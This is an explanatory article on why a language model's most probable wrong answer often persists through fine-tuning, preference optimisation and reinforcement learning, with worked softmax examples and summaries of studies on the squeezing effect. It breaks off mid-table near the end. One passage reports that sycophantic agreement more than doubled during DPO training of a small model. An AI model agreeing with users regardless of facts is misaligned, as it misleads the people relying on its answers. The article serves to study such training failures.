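# Why a model's strongest existing error often survives corrective training

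## How training changes a model's probabilities, and what its strongest error is

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of a prompt. Its first and longest phase of training, on general text, sets most of those probabilities. Developers then train it further, and much of this later training aims to make mistakes less likely by giving the model good answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, or a reward for being right. This corrective training usually lowers the error rate. But the model's strongest error on a prompt, meaning the wrong answer it gave the highest probability before corrective training, often remains more probable than the right answer afterwards, and sometimes its probability increases.

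For example, *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge in three open models, includes the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same designation. Google's Gemma 2 9B gives "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo", which counts as correct, 0.012. "BMW Group" gets 0.001, and "Stellantis", "BMW engines" and the full name "Volvo Buses" get almost nothing. "Volvo Buses" never came up in 1,000 sampled answers.

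Now suppose (these numbers are invented) that further training raises the probability of "Volvo", the only answer counted as correct, to 0.35 and lowers that of "BMW" to 0.45. The error rate for sampled answers falls from almost 99% to 65%, a large improvement, but the most probable answer is still "BMW". The leading wrong answer can even become more probable while the error rate falls. If the right answer goes from 0.20 to 0.35 and the leading wrong answer from 0.40 to 0.50, with all the loss falling on less likely mistakes, errors drop from 80% to 65% and the leading mistake makes up a larger share of them.

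### From scores to an answer

Models do not handle whole answers at once. They work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. At each position the network computes one number per token, its logit, an unnormalised score that can take any value. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

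Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that the logarithm of a token's probability equals its logit minus a constant that all tokens share. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If we treat "BMW" and "Volvo" as single tokens, the ratio is about 63 to 1 and the gap is about 4.15. The formula doesn't measure truth, so a high probability means only that a continuation is typical of the text the model learned from. On the Volvo prompt, the typical continuation of "B58" is the engine.

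The model still has to produce one token from this distribution. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so it produces "BMW" (0.761) about three times in four and "Volvo" (0.012) about once in eighty. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. A setting called temperature divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax, which changes the ratios between the probabilities but not their order. At $T = 0.5$ the 63-to-1 ratio becomes about 4,000 to 1, and at $T = 2$ it shrinks to about 8 to 1.

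Greedy decoding therefore has a threshold. Its output depends only on which logit is largest, so it stays the same until the right answer's logit passes that of the strongest error. In the invented training round above, the logit gap between "BMW" and "Volvo" shrank by 94%, from 4.15 to 0.25, without changing the greedy answer. A little more training, to probabilities of 0.39 for "BMW" and 0.41 for "Volvo", would change the greedy answer to "Volvo" but reduce the sampled error rate only from 65% to 59%.

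When a model's most probable answer is right, greedy decoding always gives it, while sampling sometimes misses it. When the most probable answer is wrong, greedy decoding is always wrong, but sampling occasionally produces the right answer. On the roughly 1,700 questions in *Inside-Out*, greedy decoding answered 21.2% correctly on average across the three models, compared with 13.3% for a randomly chosen sample, so even the more accurate method got nearly four in five questions wrong.

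Majority voting over many samples does not solve the problem. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so a wrong answer that is more probable than the right one will almost certainly get more votes. If the wrong answer "BMW" has probability 0.45 and the right answer "Volvo" has 0.35, a single sample is right 35% of the time, but a vote over thousands of samples is almost never right. This can happen even when the right answer is not rare. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) took 16 responses per question from three models on 150 questions, and in 43% of the cases where the majority was wrong, at least one of the 16 responses was correct.

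When an answer is longer than one token, greedy decoding may not produce the most probable answer, because it picks the most probable token at each step. Suppose one first token has probability 0.40 and leads to two equally likely answers, at 0.20 each, while another has probability 0.35 and leads to only one answer. Greedy decoding picks the first token and ends on an answer with probability 0.20, even though the other token's answer has probability 0.35. When a model reasons at length before answering, an answer's probability is the total probability of all the texts that end in it, and the strongest error is the wrong answer with the largest total. Greedy decoding often produces that answer, but not necessarily.

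### How developers correct a model

*WildTrace* (2026) reports that current training recipes generally combine supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The open model *Olmo 3* (2025) was trained with these methods in that order.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts that come with a target response. The loss, known as cross-entropy, is the negative log-probability of the target, added up over its tokens:

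$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{l} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_l$ the target's $l$-th token, $y_{<l}$ the tokens before it and $\pi_\theta$ the probability under the model in training. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the slope of this loss with respect to the logits as prediction minus target. With "Volvo" as the target, a step of training pushes up the logit of "Volvo" with a strength of 0.988 and pushes down that of "BMW" with a strength of 0.761. So SFT presses hardest on whichever wrong answer leads, which is good news for anyone hoping to remove it. But the loss contains no term for rank. When "Volvo" rises from 0.012 to 0.35 the loss on this prompt falls from 4.42 to 1.05, and "BMW" is still first. A prompt that is missing from the training data gets these pushes only indirectly, through its similarity to prompts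 that are present.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs. For each prompt there is a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed minimising the average over all pairs of

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_w}{\rho_l}\right)$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the probability of the preferred response under the model in training, divided by its probability under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected response. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the one produced by SFT. It appears in the formula because the method is derived from a reinforcement learning problem that combines a reward with a penalty, of strength $\beta$,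 for drifting away from the starting model.

The DPO loss depends on how the model's probabilities have changed relative to the reference model's, not on how high they are. Suppose "Volvo" is the preferred answer, "BMW" is the rejected one, and $\beta = 0.1$. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so the ratio of their probabilities is 1 for both answers and the loss is 0.693, however far ahead "BMW" is. If training moves "Volvo" to 0.10 and "BMW" to 0.60, the loss falls to 0.58 because the gap has narrowed relative to the reference, even though "BMW" is still six times as likely as "Volvo".

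Unlike SFT, DPO directly lowers the log-probability of the rejected response while raising that of the preferred one. It gives more weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly relative to the reference. When the rejected response is already unlikely, the negative gradient that lowers it can shift probability towards the response that was already most likely, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. Developers use DPO despite this risk because pairs contain information that good answers alone do not. *Olmo 3* found that more SFT on only the preferred responses lowered the model's scores on every evaluation task, while DPO on the full pairs raised them.

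Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, needs no target response at all, only a way to score whatever the model produces. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. For each question the model samples a group of answers, a checker or a reward model gives each answer a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm converts rewards into advantages by comparing them within the group:

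$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one answer in a group of eight is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. Training then makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. A group whose answers all earn the same reward gives no signal. Two mechanisms keep the steps small. One limits how much the model can gain from changing a token's probability in a single update, and the other penalizes departures from a reference model, as in the problem from which DPO is derived. The older algorithm PPO trained a separate network to estimate the expected reward on a question. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this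 usually requires many more samples per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt, and its 7-billion-parameter model rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark of competition problems.

### Where the training responses come from

Data are on-policy when the current model generated them, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere, such as people, another model or an old dataset. The labels describe data, though surveys tend to apply them to algorithms. For example, *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) classifies DPO as off-policy, because it usually runs on a fixed dataset, and GRPO as on-policy, because it keeps drawing fresh samples. But DPO can use either kind of data. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) tried both and found that on-policy preference pairs helped mostly on tasks with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. Some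 training falls in between. Developers can generate a batch of pairs from a recent checkpoint and mix it with older data, which *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes as a way to limit cost. Reinforcement learning that takes several steps on one batch also becomes what *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls "slightly off-policy".

How well training reduces the strongest error depends heavily on the source of the data. On the Volvo prompt, a wrong response sampled from Gemma itself will nearly always be some form of "BMW", so on-policy training mostly lowers the probability of that answer. An off-policy dataset might instead contain "Scania" as the rejected answer. Training on that pair lowers the probability of an answer that was already very unlikely, and doesn't directly lower the probability of "BMW". Ren and Sutherland make the more general point that off-policy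 responses, both preferred and rejected, tend to be ones to which the model already assigns low probability.

### One wrong answer, or one kind of failure

People use "strongest error" in two senses. In the strict sense, the one used so far, it is the wrong answer with the highest probability on a single prompt. In the looser sense, it is the kind of failure that accounts for most errors across many prompts, which is better called a "dominant failure mode". Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whatever the facts, is a familiar candidate. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked sycophantic agreement through the training of OLMo-3-7B and found that its rate more than doubled during DPO and that the increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed.

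The most common kind of failure across many prompts may not be the strongest error on any of them. Suppose that on each of a thousand prompts, the right answer has probability 0.60, a slip peculiar to that prompt has 0.10, and flattering replies have 0.30 in total, with no single reply above 0.05. Flattery then makes up three quarters of all failures, but the slip is the strongest error on every prompt because it is more probable than any single flattering reply.

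A study of physics problems shows that it can be hard to get from one sense to the other. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models apply textbook formulas outside the conditions where those formulas hold. For example, extending the linear rule to a doubling of carbon dioxide gives a warming effect of 5.35 watts per square metre, while the correct logarithmic formula gives 3.71. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct numerical answers. Its accuracy on 46 held-out problems of this type rose from 2.2% to 16.8%, but on the training problems, the share of wrong answers that matched the inapplicable standard formula rose from 29.8% to 74.5%.

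Ran and colleagues caution that the errors before and after training come from different sets of physical mechanisms, so these shares do not show that any individual failure got worse. The problems that training fixed dropped out of the count. That alone cannot explain the result on held-out mechanisms, where the share rose by about 20 points from 31% while accuracy improved by only 2 to 9 points. A plausible explanation is that training removed calculation and coding slips, so a model that picks the wrong formula now evaluates it correctly. This would make the most common mistake more common even though the model had become more competent.

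None of this shows how the probability of the standard-formula answer changed on any one problem, which is what the softmax mathematics describes. A model assigns logits to tokens in a particular context, not to kinds of failure such as sycophancy or formula misuse. Applying a result about one prompt to a kind of failure therefore requires measuring the probabilities of the failing responses on the same prompts before and after training. Even for a single prompt, Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect only for the choice of one token, and they warn that it can become more complicated when training involves whole responses and also pushes some probabilities up.

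## A four-answer example of the softmax arithmetic

Suppose a question has four possible answers, each a single token. Before corrective training, the model gives the strongest error, A, a probability of 0.60. The correct answer, C, has 0.25, and two other errors, B and D, have 0.13 and 0.02. Sampled answers are wrong 75% of the time, and greedy decoding always produces A. D corresponds to "Scania" on the Volvo prompt, the unlikely rejected response from an off-policy dataset.

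### Punishing an unlikely error

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives, for an answer $y$,

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Raising some logit $z_v$ slightly affects the first term only if $v$ is $y$. It always affects the second term, whose slope is $e^{z_v}$ divided by the sum, and that is $p_v$ itself. So

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v} = \mathbb{1}[v = y] - p_v$$

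where $\mathbb{1}[v=y]$ equals 1 when $v$ is $y$ and 0 otherwise. An SFT step on $y$ adds a multiple of this quantity to every logit, and a negative gradient on $y$ subtracts it. The multiple is the step size. It is 1 throughout this example, far larger than in real training, so that the changes are visible to two decimal places.

A negative gradient on D lowers D's logit by 0.98, which is 1 minus its probability, and raises every other answer's logit by that answer's probability. Each answer's new probability is its old probability times $e$ to the power of its logit change, divided by the sum of these products, 1.570.

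| Answer | Before | Logit change | Before × e^change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (strongest error) | 0.60 | +0.60 | 1.093 | 0.70 |
| C (correct) | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.321 | 0.20 |
| B (error) | 0.13 | +0.13 | 0.148 | 0.09 |
| D (error, punished) | 0.02 | −0.98 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

The step made D about a quarter as likely as before, as intended, and B also shrank. But the strongest error, A, grew from 0.60 to 0.70, the correct answer, C, lost a fifth of its probability, and the total error rose from 0.75 to 0.80. D started at only 0.02, so most of A's gain came from C and B.

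Smaller steps move the probabilities in the same direction. With a step size of 0.1, A goes to 0.611 and C to 0.246. Repetition makes things worse, because the push on D's logit doesn't weaken as D disappears. It approaches 1 instead. After three full steps D is down to 0.0002, A has reached 0.89 and C has fallen to 0.08. (In DPO the push does eventually fade, as the pair's weight in the loss shrinks.)

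### Why the most likely remaining answer must gain

Write $\Delta_i$ for the change in answer $i$'s logit. Its new probability is

$$p_i' = p_i \, \frac{e^{\Delta_i}}{\sum_j p_j e^{\Delta_j}}$$

The denominator is an average of the factors $e^{\Delta_j}$, weighted by the old probabilities, so an answer gains probability exactly when its factor is above average. A negative gradient on $y$ gives every other answer $\Delta_j = p_j$ and gives $y$ $\Delta_y = p_y - 1$, which is negative. The most likely remaining answer therefore has the largest factor. Because $y$ has a strictly smaller one, the largest factor is above average and the most likely remaining answer must gain, which proves the squeezing effect.

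By the same comparison, $y$ must lose probability because its factor is the smallest. Changing the step size multiplies every $\Delta$ by the same number, so the argument still holds.

C lost probability even though its logit went up. Its logit rose by 0.25, but the weighted average rise was about 0.42, because A carries most of the weight and rose the most. For small steps, $e^{\Delta}$ is close to $1 + \Delta$, and the weighted average of the logit changes is $\sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$. To first order, then, another answer gains only if

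$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

In the example the sum of squares is 0.440, and subtracting D's 0.02 gives a threshold of 0.42. A is above it, while C and B are below. (At the full step size of 1, the exact threshold is 0.45.)

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, explains the effect through the softmax denominator. Training can make D less probable by lowering D's logit or by enlarging the sum that D's exponential is divided by. The exponential function is steepest at the highest logit, so raising that logit by a given amount enlarges the sum the most. Adding 0.1 to A's logit increases the sum by 6.3%, while adding 0.1 to B's increases it by 1.4%. Gradient descent follows the steepest direction, so A gets most of the upward push. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves a matching lemma for reinforcement learning, where the push also scales with the punished token's probability.

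The proof does not depend on which answer is correct. If A were right, the same negative gradient on D would raise accuracy from 60% to 70%. Suppose two prompts have these same four probabilities, but A is right on the first and C is right on the second. Applying the negative gradient to D on both raises average accuracy from 42.5% to 45%, even though the strongest error on the second prompt, A, becomes more likely. An average over many prompts can therefore hide squeezing, as long as the model's most probable answer is right often enough.

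### Steps that weaken the strongest error

The next table applies other kinds of training step to the same starting point.

| Step | A (strongest error) | C (correct) | B | D | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Negative gradient on D | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.80 |
| Negative gradient on B | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Negative gradient on A | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
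| SFT on C | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| DPO pair, C over D | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.52 |
| DPO pair, C over A | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

An SFT step on C raises C's logit by 0.75 and lowers each wrong answer's logit by that answer's own probability, so A's logit falls by 0.60, B's by 0.13 and D's by 0.02. One step makes C the most likely answer, and a second brings C's probability to 0.70 and A's to 0.20. This is the reverse of the squeezing effect. The same softmax term that raised A when training penalized D now lowers A, because the sign of the whole gradient has flipped.

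Punishing A directly also helps, though more slowly. A's logit falls by only 0.40, since the push is 1 minus its probability, and A is still the most likely answer after one step. A second step puts C ahead by 0.52 to 0.26. All the other answers gain this time because A's probability is larger than the sum of squares, which makes the threshold negative. Punishing B still lowers the correct answer's probability. For C to gain from a small negative step, the punished answer needs a probability of at least 0.19, and A is the only error that large.

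But punishing the strongest error promotes the runner-up, whether or not it is correct. In the example, the runner-up is correct. If the labels were swapped, so that the correct answer started at 0.13 and the second error at 0.25, two steps against A would raise the second error to 0.52 and the correct answer to only 0.20. Greedy decoding would then switch from one wrong answer to another. SFT on the correct answer avoids this problem because its training target is the answer that should gain probability.

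When both answers in a DPO pair are single tokens following the same prompt, the softmax terms of the upward and downward pushes cancel. For the pair C over D, the change in each logit is

$$(\mathbb{1}[v = C] - p_v) - (\mathbb{1}[v = D] - p_v) = \mathbb{1}[v = C] - \mathbb{1}[v = D]$$

C's logit rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and the other two don't change. A's probability still drops from 0.60 to 0.42, but only because C takes a larger share of the total. B's probability shrinks by the same factor, so A remains 4.6 times as likely as B. SFT on C, by contrast, narrows A's lead over B. The pair C over A, which on-policy sampling would be likely to produce, lowers A's logit directly and gives the best result in the table.

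Even with perfect cancellation, a pair can strengthen an error outside it. Suppose D, at 0.02, is the correct answer, and the pair has D as the preferred answer and B, at 0.13, as the rejected one. Raising D's logit by 1 adds less to the softmax sum than lowering B's logit by 1 removes, so the sum shrinks and every answer outside the pair becomes more likely. D rises to 0.06, which cuts the error rate from 98% to 94%, but A, the strongest error, also rises, from 0.60 to 0.63. For small steps, answers outside the pair gain probability whenever the preferred answer is less likely than the rejected one.

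### What Ren and Sutherland prove

The result for D in the example is an instance of a more general analysis. Ren and Sutherland calculate the ratio of each answer's probability after a negative step to its probability before, and from it they derive two guarantees:

- The punished answer becomes less likely.
- The answer that was most likely among the rest becomes more likely.

The paper also describes three trends that usually hold, though it doesn't prove them for every distribution. First, likely answers tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. Second, the more peaked the starting distribution, the fewer answers gain, until only the top one does. Third, the effect is stronger when the punished answer was already unlikely. A larger learning rate amplifies these effects.

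The threshold formula explains most of these trends. In a flat distribution, the sum of squares equals the probability of any single answer, so the threshold is zero and all the other answers gain equally. As the distribution gets more peaked, the sum of squares rises and fewer answers exceed the threshold. Lowering the punished answer's probability also raises the threshold if the sum of squares stays about the same.

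Under the third trend, Ren and Sutherland expect punishing a less likely answer to hurt the other answers more and help the top answer more. Only the first part holds in the four-answer example. C, the correct answer, falls further when training punishes D (to 0.204) than when it punishes B (to 0.216). But A, the strongest error, gains less in absolute terms when training punishes D, reaching 0.70 instead of 0.73, because punishing B frees more probability.

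"Squeezes more" can also mislead when a distribution is already very peaked, because the top answer has little left to gain. Suppose A starts at 0.96, C at 0.02, B at 0.015 and D at 0.005. A full step against D raises A by only 0.025, to 0.985, but C falls from 0.02 to 0.008. That is a loss of 60%, compared with 18% in the original example. For a correct answer that the model rarely gives, the relative loss matters more, because it determines how many more samples the model needs to produce that answer.

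Ren and Sutherland checked the predictions in a toy classifier with 50 classes, random input features and a single training step. When every class started with a probability near 0.02, punishing one spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then used a peaked distribution in which classes 5 to 11 were fairly likely and class 11 was the most likely. Punishing class 11 moved its probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. Punishing class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, greatly increased the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was stronger with 1,000 classes. Punishing a very unlikely class is the case closest to training on an off-policy rejected response.

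Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, repeated these toy cases and also found squeezing when they punished a very unlikely class, but the largest change in their run was only about three millionths. That fits the arithmetic if the top class already held almost all the probability. So although the top answer is guaranteed to gain, the gain may be negligible.

The proof covers only one step of plain gradient descent on the choice of one token. It assumes that training changes only the network's final layer, which turns the feature vector, a list of numbers representing the prompt, into logits. The feature vector itself stays fixed. Under these conditions, the logit changes are exactly those in the example, with a step size equal to the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector. In a real model, training also changes the earlier layers, and a step on one prompt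 affects others. The proof also covers only the negative gradient, without DPO's upward push on the preferred response.

### Why the cancellation fails in longer responses

That last simplification matters because, in the one-token pair, the upward push removed the squeezing entirely. If the same happened at every position of a longer response, DPO would not squeeze at all. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the exact gradient for whole responses, which shows where the cancellation stops. A gradient step on the DPO loss changes the logit of token $v$ at position $t$ of the preferred response $y_w$ in proportion to

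$$c \left( \mathbb{1}[v = y_{w,t}] - \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{w,<t}) \right)$$

and at position $t$ of the rejected response $y_l$ in proportion to

$$-c \left( \mathbb{1}[v = y_{l,t}] - \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{l,<t}) \right)$$

The shared weight $c$ is $\beta$ times a factor that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair. *The Alignment Paradox* states that each softmax term depends on the text before the token, and that the two terms are equal only while the two preceding texts are the same.

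Ren gives the example of a preferred response that begins "I think" and a rejected one that begins "I don't believe". If each word is one token, both responses have "I" at the first position after the same prompt, so the two pushes cancel completely. At the second position, the context is still identical but the tokens differ. The softmax terms cancel, leaving an upward push on "think" and a downward push on "don't", just as in the one-token pair. From the third position on, the contexts differ. The rejected response has "believe" after "I don't", and the preferred response has no token in that context whose upward push could offset the negative gradient.

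Suppose the model's next-token probabilities at that point match the four-answer example, and the rejected response continues with D. The step on this context is then the lone negative gradient from the first table, which raises A from 0.60 to 0.70. A 200-token rejected response that diverges from the preferred one at the second word has 198 such positions. Many of its tokens may be likely ones, such as the end of a common phrase, and lowering their probability does little harm. Squeezing is strongest when the token being lowered is already unlikely.

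In a real network, however, all contexts share the same parameters, so some of the upward push on the preferred response carries over to the rejected response's contexts. How much carries over depends on how similar the contexts' feature vectors are. Suppose for simplicity that two contexts have the same four probabilities, and that the preferred response continues with C in one and the rejected response continues with D in the other. The table shows what happens in the rejected response's context when different shares of the upward push carry over.

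| Share of the upward push that carries over | A (strongest error) | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| A quarter | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Half | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| All | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The strongest error gains probability unless a little under 40% of the push carries over. This is a favourable case, because once two texts diverge, the preferred one will rarely continue with the token that would be right in the other's context. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts are dissimilar.

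Ren tested whether squeezing can build up even when positive and negative pushes are paired, using a model that predicts each token only from the one before it. The vocabulary had 16 tokens, the feature vectors were random and frozen, and the positive and negative training sequences were random strings of equal length. Training on the positive sequences alone made the model's predictions flatter. Adding equally strong negative sequences made them noticeably more peaked, though the most likely token sometimes changed during training. Ren's summary is that positive gradients spread probability out while negative gradients concentrate it.

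The first half of that result is close to inevitable, since the training targets were uniformly random and a model that learns them should make flat predictions. The second half is more informative, but random pushes up and down would spread the logits somewhat even without squeezing, which would make the distribution more peaked. The experiment shows that pairing doesn't keep predictions balanced when contexts differ, but not how much of the sharpening comes from the softmax term or how strong the effect is on real text.

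Cancellation can also fail for a pair of one-token answers when training changes more than the final layer. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the preferred answer can then lose probability if the model's representation of it is very similar to that of the rejected answer.

The arithmetic suggests a remedy, which is to weaken the negative gradient when the rejected response is already unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi do this by multiplying the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by a gate between 0 and 1. In one version the gate is

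$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. For a single-token answer, $s$ is just its probability. The gate is then about 0.02 for D, 0.82 for B and practically 1 for A, so it nearly switches off the harmful step and leaves the useful one alone. With the gate, a lone negative gradient on D would move A only from 0.60 to 0.602.

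In the one-token pair C over D, the gate also removes most of D's softmax term, which would otherwise cancel the downward push on A. The step becomes almost the same as SFT on C and ends with A at 0.33 and C at 0.53. A, the strongest error, falls further than it would under ordinary DPO, even though it is not in the pair. The size of the problem such a gate would fix varies widely in practice. Mouiche and Bahi ran standard DPO on the same dataset of human preferences for two models and found that the probability of preferred responses fell steeply for the small model Pythia-410M but hardly at all for LLaMA-7B.

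## Preference training on small open models

The squeezing proof covers one training step on one token, in a network whose earlier layers stay fixed. To see what happens over thousands of steps on whole responses, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small open models and tracked the probabilities of many possible responses during training. They used four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion.

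Each run used 5,000 random examples from one of two datasets. Anthropic-HH contains conversations in which people picked the better of two replies from an assistant, and UltraFeedback contains replies rated by GPT-4. SFT used only the preferred replies.

Ren and Sutherland then took 500 of the training prompts and paired each with 14 kinds of response. These included the preferred and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, good answers to other questions, an unrelated English sentence and scrambled words. After every 100 training examples, they computed the average log-probability of each kind of response over the 500 prompts. Most of these responses never appeared in training, so changes in their log-probabilities are side effects of the training.

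### Three factors in each update

To interpret the curves, Ren and Sutherland break the effect of one small update into three factors. If the model trains on prompt $x_u$ with response $y_u$, its log-probabilities on another prompt $x_o$ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \; A(x_o)\; K(x_o, x_u)\; G(x_u, y_u)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. It is easiest to read the factors from right to left:

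- $G$ is the loss's push on the logits of the training example. For SFT it is prediction minus target.
- $K$ measures how similar the two examples are to the model, and so how much of the push carries over from one to the other. It compares the directions in which the two examples would move the model's parameters, and its technical name is the empirical neural tangent kernel.
- $A$ depends only on the current predictions for $x_o$. It turns logit changes into log-probability changes by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities.

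In the four-answer example, where the strongest error A has probability 0.60 and the correct answer C has 0.25, an SFT step on C with a step size of 0.1 raises C's logit by 0.075 and lowers A's by 0.06. Suppose a second prompt, not included in the training step, has the same four probabilities and receives half of each logit change. C's logit then rises by 0.0375 and A's falls by 0.03. The probability-weighted average logit change is about −0.01, and subtracting it gives log-probability changes of +0.047 for C and −0.02 for A. On this second prompt, C's probability rises from 0.250 to 0.262 and A's falls from 0.600 to 0.588.

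For DPO, the formula has two products of $K$ and $G$, one for the preferred response and one, with the opposite sign, for the rejected response. The similarities in the two products differ once the responses diverge, so the pushes stop cancelling in longer responses.

The formula describes one step, so explaining a whole training run also requires assuming that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. Ren and Sutherland checked this directly on a small classifier of handwritten digits, where training on 4s also made the model more inclined to confuse 4s with 9s. Calculating $K$ for language models requires too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on its size and found that the bound was relatively stable.

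### Similar responses rise and then fall during SFT

During SFT, the preferred response's log-probability rose throughout, from about −130 to −90. The log-probabilities of several responses the model never trained on rose slightly at first and then declined. These included the rejected response, rephrasings of the preferred response and even the unrelated English sentence. The log-probability of scrambled words fell from the start.

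Ren and Sutherland explain these curves by two opposing effects. Raising the probability of the preferred response also raises the probability of responses the model treats as similar, which to a small degree includes any ordinary English sentence. But probabilities must sum to 1, so the same training pushes other responses down. They argue that the indirect upward push weakens as the model fits its targets, so the downward push comes to dominate. This can't be the whole explanation, because at each position the upward push on the target token equals the total downward push on all the others, and the two fade together. The balance between the two effects must also change for the curves to turn.

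During SFT, the probability of one kind of wrong response kept rising. These responses were good answers to other questions in the training set. The model was trained on each answer with its own prompt, and part of the increase in probability carried over to prompts where the answer doesn't belong. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with facts or phrases from another. SFT can therefore strengthen particular wrong answers without any negative gradient. However, a very unlikely response can become many times more likely and still almost never appear.

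Similarity in this sense is only loosely related to meaning. Training on one response written by ChatGPT strongly raised the probability of others written by ChatGPT, even when their meanings were quite different.

### Where the probability went during DPO

In the DPO run that Ren and Sutherland discuss most, every response in the probe set lost probability over eight epochs (passes through the training data), including the preferred one. The rejected response fell faster than its rephrasings, and the preferred response fell more slowly than its rephrasings, which fits the three-factor account. The gap between the preferred and rejected responses kept widening, so training was succeeding as measured by the DPO loss.

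Because probabilities sum to 1, when some responses lose probability, others must gain it. Ren and Sutherland found this gain in what they call the greedy response, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63. That increase was larger than the one SFT produced for the preferred response, even though SFT trained directly on that response.

However, this greedy response is not text that the model would write. Ren and Sutherland fed the model the preferred response one token at a time. At each position they recorded the probability of the most likely next token, then continued with the preferred text even if that token differed from it. The figure of −63 is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. For a hypothetical 100-token response, a rise from −113 to −63 would mean that the typical top probability went from about 0.32 to 0.53.

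The rise in the greedy sum shows that the model became more certain of its next token, but not that any particular answer became more likely, because the sum can rise even when the top token changes between checkpoints. Where the top token is also the preferred response's token, it contributes equally to the greedy sum and to the preferred response's log-probability. Since the greedy sum rose while that log-probability fell, the growing difference must come from positions where some other token ended up on top.

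The experiment also doesn't show that these other tokens were errors. If the preferred response has "I think" and the model favours "I believe", the model hasn't made an error. The two datasets record which of two replies someone preferred, and most of their prompts have many acceptable answers. The result supports the squeezing effect in real models, but it doesn't establish that DPO strengthened their strongest errors. Ren and Sutherland say only that the most probable tokens need not form a preferred response, and they suggest that the added certainty may explain why models sometimes keep repeating the same phrase.

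The curves were similar in the other models, except that the preferred response's probability first rose and then fell, so a short run could have ended while it was still above its starting value. In one comparison, Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after zero, one or ten epochs of SFT, and the probabilities of the tracked responses fell fastest after ten. This is expected from the softmax arithmetic, since long SFT makes the distribution more peaked and the rejected response less likely.

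*Gradient-Gated DPO* reports the same pattern for Pythia-410M trained with DPO on Anthropic-HH. Log-probability fell by 10.7 for the preferred response, 25.7 for the rejected response and 27.8 for other responses, while it rose by 6.1 for the most likely response. A fall of 10.7 makes a whole response about 45,000 times less likely.

### Training on the rejected responses first

Squeezing harms other answers most when the rejected response is already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland therefore propose making it more likely before DPO by training on both the preferred and rejected responses during SFT. DPO then runs as usual.

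The four-answer example shows why this can help. Suppose a first stage raises the probability of D, the rejected answer, and lowers the probabilities of the other three answers in proportion. The table gives the result of one full negative step on D from three starting points.

| D before the step | A (strongest error), before and after | C (correct), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.25 → 0.20 |
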